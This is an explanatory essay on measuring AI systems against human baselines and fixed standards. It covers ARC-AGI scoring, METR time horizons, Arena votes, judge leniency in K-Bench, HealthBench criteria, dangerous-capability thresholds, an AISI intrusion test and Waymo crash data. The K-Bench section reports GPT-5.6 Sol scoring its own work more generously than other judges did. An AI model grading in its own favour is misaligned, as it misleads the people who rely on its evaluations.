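The same paper also reports that the average success rate per task was 75 percent and that people solved 66 percent of all the test grids they attempted. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the average individual at 60 percent. Even these figures may overstate people's ability, because participants could skip puzzles that looked hard and earn more by moving on to easier ones. The organisers counted a puzzle as attempted only if someone looked at it for more than five seconds, so quicker skips did not count as failures. But some people would surely have solved more without the time limit.

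The choice among these figures made no difference in May 2025, when the best model scored 3 percent, but it matters now. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition scored 91.25 percent on the private tasks. This is well above the average person's score by any of the three estimates, but below the panel's 100 percent. The panel's figure combines the successes of hundreds of people, and no individual is known to have achieved it on the whole test. Comparing the winner with individuals would require knowing what share of them score above 91 percent, which can't be worked out from an average.

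### The current version of ARC-AGI

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and how to win. Ten members of the public try each game without having seen it before, and the organisers consider it for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten complete every level.

An AI system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system needs a actions, it gets (h/a)² for that level, with a cap slightly above 100 percent. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent. The organisers set the baseline at the median number of actions used by the people who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of people is even.

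The baseline excludes people who never finish the level. Suppose four out of ten people finish a level, in 10, 16, 20 and 40 actions, and the baseline is 20 actions. If scores are capped at 100 percent, the four finishers get 100, 100, 100 and 25 percent, and the other six get zero. The ten people average 32.5 percent on a scale where "human" performance is 100 percent. The real gap is often smaller, since six or more people solved many of the games.

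The benchmark launched with scores of "100%" for people and under 1 percent for AI. A forum user called momom2 described this contrast as "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers had chosen the measure to get the result. That accusation goes too far, because the organisers published the rules, and the gap was so wide that a more lenient formula would hardly have closed it. But momom2 is right that 100 percent isn't a typical person's score. The organisers have since released data from 458 participants, described in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, so that others can calculate different baselines.

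How far the gap has now closed depends on the test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026 that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter for OpenAI's models. The standard software carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapter also preserves its internal reasoning between moves. In late July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended on the test conditions.

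OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but that figure also seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. The standard software treats models from all companies alike, so a reader may reasonably prefer its score for comparing Astra with its rivals.

ARC Prize also found that, on 96 percent of the levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. But Astra was more expensive. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. A participant completed about nine games in a session and cost at most about $20 a game.

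### Human time and blind comparisons

Instead of a single human score, some newer measures use people to set the scale. METR's time horizons do this with working time. METR has skilled people do each software task and records how long the successful ones take. It then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the time people need for a task, h is the model's horizon, β sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h. If its horizon is 4 hours and β is 1, it will succeed on 88 percent of one-hour tasks and 12 percent of 16-hour tasks. Someone who needs 80 percent reliability can count on it only for tasks of up to about an hour and a half.

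Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 719 minutes means it completes about half of the tasks that take people twelve hours. It doesn't mean the model works for twelve hours, or matches people who finish such tasks reliably. The figure also depends on whose completion times METR uses. If outsiders take five times as long to fix faults in a program as the engineers who maintain it, a horizon based on outsiders' times will be five times as long. Growth over time is less sensitive to this choice, because a constant factor cancels out when one horizon is divided by another.

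GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, compares finished work instead. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their jobs, such as a legal brief or a financial spreadsheet, along with their own solutions. Other professionals from the same occupation then judged a human solution against a model's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons.

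Experienced professionals are a much better reference group than anonymous online workers. But reporting how often a model "won or tied" can make it look better than the professionals when it is only level with them. A model that wins 40 percent of the comparisons, ties 20 percent and loses 40 percent is level, yet it wins or ties 60 percent of the time. The win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are, which matters because a firm can correct a clumsy paragraph much more easily than an invented figure in a tax return.

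### Placing models within a human population

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* aims to replace "the average human" with the whole world's population. It gives each test item a level of difficulty,

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer the item correctly and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, an item that one person in ten would answer correctly is at level 1, and an item that one in a hundred would answer correctly is at level 2. This allows a claim such as "the model can do reasoning tasks that only one person in a hundred can do", even if the tasks come from different tests.

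Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world, so the method uses a language model to estimate p. The researchers tell the model what the item is, who took it and how many of them succeeded, then ask how many people in the world would succeed. The data come mainly from school tests, such as the international PISA study, and from tests of reasoning. To check the method, the researchers had it predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best version made only small errors. That is encouraging, but it can't show whether the estimates hold for people unlike anyone in the samples. One early result is that current AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other abilities.

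*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes collecting new data by testing systems and people on ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the tests with the same instructions and tools as the systems. For each faculty, researchers would report the share of the sample that the system outperforms, along with the uncertainty in that estimate.

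This would be a large improvement on a single average, but readers could easily misinterpret the resulting profiles. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. They are related in people, so the real share would be higher, but still well below half. The profile would also compare the system only with educated adults, since the sample excludes people with less schooling.

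The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used a cheaper method to place groups of people on the same capability scale as the models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It collected the groups' scores from earlier studies and estimated each group's capability as if it were another model.

| Group | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Experts in the subject | 2.54 |
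| Committees of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81, between the experts and the committees. The order of the groups looks sensible, but most groups have only two to four scores. No single person achieved the top performers' figure of 4.53, which combines one score from a mathematician with three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and one from a leading player on a test of recognising places in photographs.

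The order also depends on which benchmarks are included. The table uses only technical and scientific ones. When the Lab added common-sense tests, average people ranked above experts. The average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people but were hard for AI, so their high scores produced a high capability estimate. The experts had few scores on those tests. Models can be ranked this way because many have taken both kinds of test, and the Lab recommends collecting the same kind of data on people.

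A fair human baseline must also come from people whose answers weren't used to select the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, experts scored 81.2 percent in one study in the collection and 69.7 percent in another. The answers of the experts in the first study were used to select the questions, which are mainly ones that experts got right and people from other fields got wrong. This selection raised the experts' score and lowered that of the others, who got 21.9 percent, less than the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options.

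### People working with AI

All these comparisons measure AI against people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluation should focus instead on how well people work with AI. In their view, benchmarks that reward AI systems for beating people encourage companies to build replacements for workers, and leave out abilities that matter in joint work, such as asking good questions or admitting uncertainty.

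The argument also affects rankings, because the system that is more accurate alone may not be the one that helps a person most. Suppose a doctor reads 80 percent of scans correctly. System A is right on 90 percent but gives no sign of when it might be wrong, and the doctor overrules it on a random fifth of the scans. Together they are right on 88 percent, better than the doctor alone but worse than A alone. System B is right on only 87 percent, but it flags the fifth of the scans on which it is least reliable, where it is right only 60 percent of the time. If the doctor takes over the flagged scans and still reads 80 percent of them correctly, the doctor and B together are right on 91 percent, more than the doctor and A together. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment in which making a system more accurate reduced the team's performance because people found it harder to predict when the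 system would fail.

The usual objection to testing with people is that it is slow and expensive. A benchmark can rank fifty models overnight, whereas a study with doctors takes months, by which time newer models may have replaced the ones it tested. Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this, and would keep standalone benchmarks for quick screening, use simulated people during development, and test with real people before deployment. They also warn that simulated people are a poor substitute for real people who are tired or biased.

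Another reason to keep standalone tests is that many systems will work alone. A driverless taxi has no driver to correct it, so the relevant comparison is between its crash rate and that of human drivers, as in Waymo's analysis. For a tool that a doctor will use, the result they achieve together is more relevant, but the evaluation still has to specify which people took part and how they used the system. In one study of creative work that Kulveit and colleagues describe, language models that gave feedback helped non-experts get closer to expert quality, while models that wrote the first draft made the experts' work worse.

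## When a decision needs a fixed standard

Outperforming a doctor or a taxi driver is enough reason to use a system only if that person would otherwise do the job. Often we could also leave the job undone. The system then has to meet a standard that doesn't depend on how well people or other systems perform, and we can sometimes calculate that standard from how much harm errors would do.

### The cost of errors

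Suppose a firm is thinking of launching a service that answers customers' questions about import duties. A right answer earns it $10 and a wrong one costs it $90, mostly in refunds. If a system is right with probability p, the firm's average gain per question is

10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90,

which is positive only if p is above 0.9. More generally, if a right answer gains g and a wrong one costs c, the break-even accuracy is c/(g + c). The formula contains no other system's score and no person's.

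The firm tests three models, and the best gets 80 percent of the questions right. The firm would lose $10 a question with that model, so it shouldn't use it, even though the model came first. Hiring a person who gets 85 percent right wouldn't help either.

| Who answers | Accuracy | Average gain per question |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three models | 80% | −$10 |
| Person | 85% | −$5 |
| Newer model | 88% | −$2 |
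| Break-even | 90% | $0 |

The newer model outperforms the person but still loses money, so the firm should drop the idea if it can. If the law requires the firm to answer every question, it should use the newer model, because losing $2 a question is better than losing $5. The model still misses the 90 percent standard, but that is a reason to reject it only when the firm is free to drop the idea.

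Both verdicts follow from the rule that a system is worth using if the result is better than what would happen without it. If nobody would otherwise do the job, the system has to meet the fixed standard, and if a person would, it has to do better than that person. In an intermediate case, where each unanswered question costs the firm $4 in lost business, a system is worth using if 100p − 90 is above −4, which means its accuracy must be above 86 percent. The newer model is above this threshold, but the person isn't.

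Even when a decision depends on comparing a model with a person, accuracy may not be the right measure. If each answer costs $3 in time for the person and 10 cents in computing for the model, the person's loss rises to $8 a question. A model with 83 percent accuracy would lose $7.10 a question, so it would be the better choice despite making more mistakes.

An average can also hide a part of the job that a system does well enough. Suppose the model with 80 percent accuracy is right 97 percent of the time on three-fifths of the questions and about 55 percent of the time on the rest. If the model can identify which group a question belongs to, the firm can let it answer only the first group and gain $7 on each question.

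Testing a system against a threshold is harder than testing it against a rival. The difficulty of the questions largely cancels out when two models answer the same ones, but not when a model's score is compared with a fixed threshold. If the questions are slightly easier than the customers' real ones, all the models score higher and their order probably stays the same, but a model that would get 88 percent of the real questions right may score 92 and pass a 90 percent threshold. A model can also pass by luck. A score of 92 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the true accuracy could easily be below 90. The firm would need about 740 questions for a score of 92 percent to be two standard errors above the threshold.

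### Votes that reject both answers

A ranking doesn't include a break-even point, so it can't show whether the leader is worth using. Suppose Arena voters prefer model A 48 times and model B 32 times one year, and mark both answers as bad 20 times. Two years later, the figures for their successors are 54, 36 and 10. The better model wins 60 percent of the decided votes in both years, so a rating calculated from those votes would show the same gap, even though voters reject both answers half as often in the later year.

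In his conference talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Peter Gostev (2026), who works at Arena, calculated the share of votes that were "both bad". He used only contests between the top 25 models, so that pairs of weak models wouldn't dominate the result. The share was roughly 17 to 20 percent before reasoning models appeared, about 12 percent after OpenAI's o1, and about 9 percent in the latest period.

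These rates count pairs in which both answers were bad, so a single model's rate of bad answers must be at least as high on average. If two models' failures were independent, a 9 percent rate for pairs would mean each model gave a bad answer 30 percent of the time, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Failures are surely not independent, because both models tend to fail on hard questions, so the true figure could be well below 30 percent.

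The improvement also varies by subject. The rejection rate in mathematics started at around 25 to 27 percent and fell a long way, while creative writing improved less. On expert software questions, the rate fell from 23.5 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 13 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Gostev found less improvement in medicine, finance and law, which a law firm could not see from the overall leaderboard.

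His main caveat is that people now send different prompts and expect more than they did three years ago. If the prompts have become harder, as he thinks, the fall in rejections understates how much the models improved. But because the standard isn't fixed, a voter in 2026 may reject an answer that would have pleased a voter in 2023. The 9 percent therefore measures how often today's users are dissatisfied with today's answers, and is a poor measure of progress. Arena could partly fix this by asking current voters to judge a sample of old prompts and answers.

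Gostev's own benchmark has a more stable criterion. It asks models about 155 nonsensical questions, such as how much of the variation in a team's release schedule comes from indentation style and how much from variable name length. A model passes if it clearly rejects the premise. The latest Claude models did well, but the GPT and Gemini models he tested went along with the nonsense about half the time. Newer models weren't reliably better, and more reasoning sometimes made the results worse. A company's models can therefore rise in Arena's rankings for years and still fail this test about half the time.

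Some users have proposed building a fixed standard into the ratings. In *Human level representation?*, a discussion started by ehalit on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one participant quotes an early version of Arena's code that counted a "both bad" vote as a tie. Another suggestion in the thread is to count it as a win for human intelligence over both models. That goes too far, because a user who dislikes two answers hasn't shown that a person would have written a better one. A third proposal, to count it as a loss to an imaginary perfect AI, is more promising. The imaginary player would represent an acceptable answer, and a model's distance from it would give some indication of the model's absolute quality. Arena would still need an extra assumption, since a vote for one answer doesn't show whether the other was acceptable.

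### Judges who agree on order but not on level

Judges who give scores instead of preferences may still interpret the scale differently. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark of scientific work, shows how large the effect can be. Nine models each worked on the same 178 requests, which users had sent to K-Dense Web, an AI service for scientists. Three separate language-model judges, who weren't told which model had produced each result, then opened the files the models had left behind and gave each of the 1,602 results an overall score from 0 to 10. A score of 8 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

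The judges ranked the nine models almost identically, with a Kendall's W of 0.955 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings. They agreed somewhat less about individual results, with an average correlation of 0.83 between pairs of judges. But they disagreed about how many models reached the standard.

| Judge | Average score it gave | Its score for Claude Opus 5 | Its score for GPT-5.6 Sol | Models reaching 8 |
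|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 6.38 | 8.29 | 8.20 | 2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.24 | 8.15 | 8.01 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.37 | 6.40 | 7.90 | 0 |

Differences in leniency between judges explain most of this. A judge's leniency, like the difficulty of a test, cancels out when the judge compares two systems. But a judge who is one point stricter when applying the pass mark has in effect raised it by one point.

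The agreement on order has limits, however. Most of the nine models are easy to rank because their average scores range from below 4 to just above 8, but the judges disagreed about first place, and two of the judges were among the models being ranked. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own work 2.85 points above its average for the other eight models, while the other two judges put it only 2.02 points above. The 0.83-point difference is about twice the gap between first and second place in the combined results. Brueckner and colleagues therefore treat the top of the table as unresolved.

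They conclude that the order of the systems is reproducible, while the level of their scores depends on how they are measured. That is right for close questions, such as whether a model averages 8, where Grok 4.5 passed GPT-5.6 Sol by a hundredth of a point. But some absolute findings hold despite the judges' disagreement. The three judges also recorded whether each result would satisfy the scientist with no follow-up. All three said no to 735 of the results, or 46 percent, and no model got a yes from a majority of the judges more than 75 percent of the time. A laboratory that needs an agent to get 95 percent of its requests right, with nobody checking, can reject all nine models without deciding which judge is too strict.

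No scientist scored the work, so nobody knows whether the lenient judges or the strict one came closer to what a scientist would accept. Having scientists grade even a hundred of the results would help. If they accepted most of the work that Grok 4.5 scored at 7 or higher, for example, 7 would be a better pass mark for that judge. Another reason to want outside graders is that K-Dense sells a scientific agent, so it has some interest in finding that models fall short without its additions.

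### From ranking to rating in machine translation

Machine translation researchers faced this choice at the annual competition held by the Conference on Machine Translation. Judges used to rank several systems' translations of the same sentence. In 2016 the organisers also tried having judges rate one translation at a time, from 0 to 100, on how well it conveyed the meaning of a reference translation. Both methods put the systems in much the same order, and in 2017 rating became the official method.

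If the winning system averages 45 out of 100, a reader can see that even the best translations are poor. But the judges differed in strictness, as K-Bench's do, so the organisers rescaled each judge's ratings by subtracting that judge's average and dividing by the spread of that judge's ratings. Suppose one judge gives three translations 80, 70 and 60, and another gives them 50, 40 and 30. After rescaling, both judges' ratings are 1, 0 and −1. Rescaling makes the ranking fairer, but it removes the information about absolute quality that the ratings were supposed to add. The organisers therefore published the original averages as well.

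### Criteria written by experts

Another way to fix a standard is to have experts write down what a good answer must contain. OpenAI's HealthBench does this for 5,000 health conversations. According to Brueckner and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes criteria such as factual accuracy and whether the answer sends the user to a doctor when necessary. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model checks whether an answer meets it.

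Suppose a user describes chest pain, and physicians have written these four criteria.

| Criterion | Points | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 | yes | no |
| Asks when the pain began | +6 | no | yes |
| Uses plain language | +4 | yes | yes |
| Advises waiting until morning | −8 | no | yes |
| Score | | 14/20 = 70% | 2/20 = 10% |

The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. A bad enough answer can score below zero. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the benchmark averages the scores of all conversations with equal weight, then raises the average to zero if it is negative.

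Such criteria leave a judge less room to be strict or lenient than K-Bench's single question about what a scientist would accept. Two judges will rarely disagree about whether an answer mentions an ambulance, though they might disagree about whether it uses plain language. Long answers also have more chances to meet the criteria, so the professional version of HealthBench adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

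HealthBench scores each system without comparing it with any other, but it has no pass mark. An answer that asks in plain language when the pain began, but doesn't mention an ambulance or waiting, would score 50 percent and might still lead to the user's death. Averaging lets points for plain language and a relevant question make up for the failure to mention an ambulance. A hospital could instead require every answer to meet the most important criteria.

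*InclusionMed* also describes PhysicianBench, a benchmark that comes closer to this. It gives AI agents 100 cases involving electronic health records and checks 670 points in their work, but counts a case as a success only if the agent passes every check for that case. This standard is much harder to meet than one that scores each check separately. With an average of 6.7 checks per case, an agent that passes each check 90 percent of the time would complete only about half of the cases if its mistakes were independent.

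### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

AI companies also use fixed standards to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of dangerous ability. OpenAI commits not to release models that reach High "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized", and it requires safeguards for models that reach Critical even while they are still in development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy similarly matched levels of ability with required protections, and that Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026.

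A threshold for requiring safeguards has to describe what a model can do rather than how it ranks, because the harm depends on what it can do. Suppose a law required safeguards only for the model that was best at breaking into computer networks. Its developer could remove them as soon as a rival released a more dangerous model. And if every company's models became twice as dangerous, the ranking would stay the same and the law would require nothing new.

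Some thresholds refer to people because the danger depends on what beginners and experts can do. Companies worry that a model might let a beginner do what only an expert could do before. To show how to report a test for this, McCaslin and colleagues imagine a company that plans to run a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems. Before running it, the company announces that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability. People with only an undergraduate science education score 60 percent. A higher score would be weak evidence that the model has expert-level ability, and would lead to more testing.

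A low score is stronger evidence than a high score because the test is easier than laboratory work. A model that can't answer multiple-choice questions presumably can't guide someone through an experiment, but a model that can answer them might still be unable to give that guidance. This reasoning assumes that the testers got the model's best performance. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a low score may come from poor prompting, or from safeguards that the testers left on and users may later bypass.

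They also want companies to say whether they chose the threshold before or after seeing the score. The timing matters for whole frameworks too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, the company said it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It may have good reasons, since the old version was written when no model was near the Critical threshold. But a standard protects nobody if a company can lower it whenever a model reaches it, so readers should compare the new thresholds with the old ones.

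### A pass-or-fail test of hacking ability

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a result relevant to such a threshold. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes AISI's hardest simulated company network so far. The network had strong security, and its designers hadn't deliberately left a way in. The two Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

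Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. These results leave little doubt that the models can complete the test reliably under these conditions, since a model with a 75 percent success rate would succeed in all 12 attempts only about 3 percent of the time. Even one success would have been important, because it would have shown that the ability exists, and an attacker can try again after a failure. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because a model that succeeds in a fifth of its attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 11 percent of the time.

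The test can't rank the two Astra models by success rate because both are at the ceiling. They still differ in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra typically needing 15.4 hours and $168, and its predecessor 42.6 hours and $429. AISI said the result supports OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached the Critical threshold. That support doesn't depend on knowing which model is faster, so the difference hardly matters for deciding on safeguards.

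AISI didn't need a human baseline for this finding either. The finding is enough for a company to decide whether to protect a model from misuse. A comparison with professional hackers would help in planning defences, and would arguably show how much the models add to the existing danger.

A pass doesn't mean that the models could break into any well-run company, because the test conditions made success easier. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the result also doesn't show what members of the public can do with them. No defenders responded to the attack, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

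### Safer than human drivers, but barred from freeways

Waymo's driverless taxis have compared well with human drivers but failed to meet a fixed standard. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) cites the company's report that, over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. But in November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways after three entered a stretch closed for construction and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

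The crash figures and the ban are compatible. An average over all driving can look excellent even if the cars do badly on one kind of road. Suppose 5 percent of the miles are on freeways, and the cars crash there twice as often as people but only 15 percent as often everywhere else. If people's crash rate is the same on both kinds of road, the cars' overall rate is

0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.24

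of the human rate, or 76 percent fewer crashes. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's cars may well be safer than people on freeways too, but the overall figure can't settle the question.

Crash statistics are also a poor measure of dangers that haven't yet caused a crash. A car that drives into a construction site may miss the workers several times before it hits one. Because Waymo's cars share their software, a fault in one is probably present in the rest. The state holds human drivers to fixed rules too. A driver who has never had an accident still gets a fine for entering a closed road, and can't avoid it by showing that other drivers are worse.

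The ban could cause more injuries than it prevents, because passengers who can't take a driverless car on the freeway may go with a human driver instead. As with the firm and its import duties, someone will do the job anyway, so the decision should rest on a comparison with people. This argument for Waymo is sound, but it requires comparing the current software with human drivers on freeways. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

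Reimer considers human drivers a reasonable starting point, but thinks driverless cars must become "magnitudes safer" to expand. That standard is a fixed multiple of human performance, and Waymo's results against it are mixed. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes its cars about five and a half times as safe, short of one order of magnitude, and 95% fewer serious crashes, which makes them 20 times as safe.

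Whether driverless cars meet a fixed standard can also depend on the city. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study covering roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 percent fewer. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) puts the reduction at 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. If each city required driverless cars to have at most half the human crash rate, Waymo could operate in Phoenix and Los Angeles but not in San Francisco, even though it crashed less often than human drivers in all three.

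To get California's ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards and respond to them safely. The condition is not based on crash rates.

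## Testing systems that outperform people

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but further tests can still reveal faults in them. Many people mistakenly regard a benchmark as finished once a system beats the human baseline. Others make a similar mistake when they consider a benchmark useless until systems reach human level.

### Baseline, ceiling and grader

A system that keeps improving may pass the human baseline, approach the test's maximum score, or become better at the task than the people who wrote the answer key or grade the answers. People tend to confuse these events, but only the last two can make a ranking of systems less reliable.

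If people score 70 percent on a test and two systems improve from 60 and 65 percent to 75 and 80, the systems are still five points apart and just as easy to rank. The item response curve has no term for human performance, and rating lists still rank chess engines that beat every person.

A test's ceiling makes strong systems harder to rank. Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that two systems scoring 99 percent may differ in ability if the test is poor at separating strong performers. But the ceiling can be well above the human baseline. Experts scored between 70 and 81 percent on GPQA Diamond, so a model could beat them and still have room to improve. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said on an Epoch AI podcast that GPQA appeared at the end of 2023 and lasted about two years before models saturated it. He thinks that even a benchmark that models saturate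 on the day of its release is useful, because it shows that they can do the task. This is an absolute claim, so it doesn't require the models' scores to differ.

The graders' limits are harder to notice because they can affect scores at any level. Once systems know more than the people who wrote the answer key, some of their correct answers lose points. Their scores may then level off well below 100 percent, which is easy to mistake for a weakness in the systems.

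### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a share e of a test's yes-or-no items have the wrong label. A system that answers correctly with probability p gets credit for its right answers on the well-labelled items and for its wrong answers on the mislabelled ones. Its observed accuracy is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e).

If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, a system that is right 99 percent of the time scores 94.1 percent, and one that is right 97 percent of the time scores 92.3 percent. The better system still ranks first, as it would at any label error rate below one half, and the gap shrinks only from 2 points to 1.8. But both scores are much too low. The better system appears to make almost six times as many mistakes as it does, and a buyer who requires 95 percent accuracy would reject both systems even though both meet that requirement.

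Wrong labels also make the gap harder to detect, but much less so in a paired comparison, where both systems answer the same items. They raise the number of items needed about fourfold if the systems answer separate sets, but only by about a quarter if the comparison is paired and the systems make their mistakes independently. Pairing helps because the label affects both systems equally when they agree, and when they disagree on a yes-or-no item, exactly one of them gets the point whether or not the label is right.

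All this assumes that each system is as likely to give the true answer on a mislabelled item as on any other. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong. System A gives the true answer 99 percent of the time, whether or not the label is correct, and scores 94.1 percent. System B gives the true answer on only 97 percent of the correctly labelled items, but it has learned to reproduce half of the wrong labels. B scores 94.7 percent and ranks first, although its true accuracy is more than four points below A's.

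A system trained on a test's published answers can learn the mistakes in the answer key. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which covers tests of identifying a word's meaning in a sentence, describes a check for this. Researchers correct the labels and see whether a model's accuracy falls on the changed items, since a model that had memorised the old answers would keep giving them.

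Two tests can also share their mistakes. *SALUS* (2026) compares the public and hidden parts of BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn questions into database queries. For the top 30 systems, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.664. Even pairs of systems that were statistically indistinguishable on the public part kept their order on the hidden part more often than chance would predict. Both parts may contain the same kinds of annotation mistake and so reward the same systems. But many of the small gaps could also be real, since a test can be too short to confirm a real difference. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro reappear in later benchmarks that reuse their questions, sometimes in many variants, which is another reason to be careful when two benchmarks agree.

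Badly written questions seem to change rankings only slightly. *BenchMarker* (2026) ranked ten language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without the flawed questions. Removing questions with writing errors moved models by up to two places, more than removing questions at random did. Removing questions that might have been in the training data, or that models could answer by a shortcut, did not change the order.

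### Hard questions and wrongly graded ones

When models saturate a benchmark, designers often build a harder one from the questions that the models still get wrong. This tends to select mislabelled questions, because good models keep failing a question whose answer key is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which other researchers had relabelled by hand. Overall, 11.1 percent of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main experiment got wrong, 61 percent of the original labels were wrong.

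The images selected because every classifier got them wrong included about a fifth of all the mislabelled images, but fewer than 2 percent of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11 percent of the selected images were what a benchmark designer would want, with a correct label and a single object that no classifier could identify.

Guo also examined two published benchmarks built from images that models had misclassified. In ImageNet-Hard, 32 percent of the images that came from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring models on these images with more accurate labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about a percentage point and moved leading models by at most two places. In ImageNet-A, about 10 percent of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. Its creators had asked people to pick out clear images of single objects, which probably helped.

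Bad grading can also make a nearly solved benchmark look difficult. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions from six physics benchmarks, correct the grading, and repair or remove faulty questions.

| Accuracy before and after correction | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 39.5% → 87.6% | 26.5% → 90.2% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
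| UGPhysics | 78.3% → 87.8% | 83.0% → 92.1% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 7.5% → 84.8% | 13.0% → 94.6% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| HLE-Physics | 47.0% → 75.7% | 47.3% → 78.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 53.5% → 85.2% | 61.0% → 87.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 28.6% → 78.2% | 32.3% → 87.5% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

The models could already solve most of PRISM-Physics, though a reader of the original scores would have thought the benchmark had years of use left. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and examinations (the top three rows), the physicists blamed the models for only 4 of the 152 failures they reviewed.

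The order of the three models stayed the same on four benchmarks and changed on PHYBench and UGPhysics. PHYBench's automatic grader compares the form of two formulas, and it gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the answer key had √6P/18, though the two are equal. Such a grader penalises a model for how it writes fractions, so the grader's errors depend on which model it is grading.

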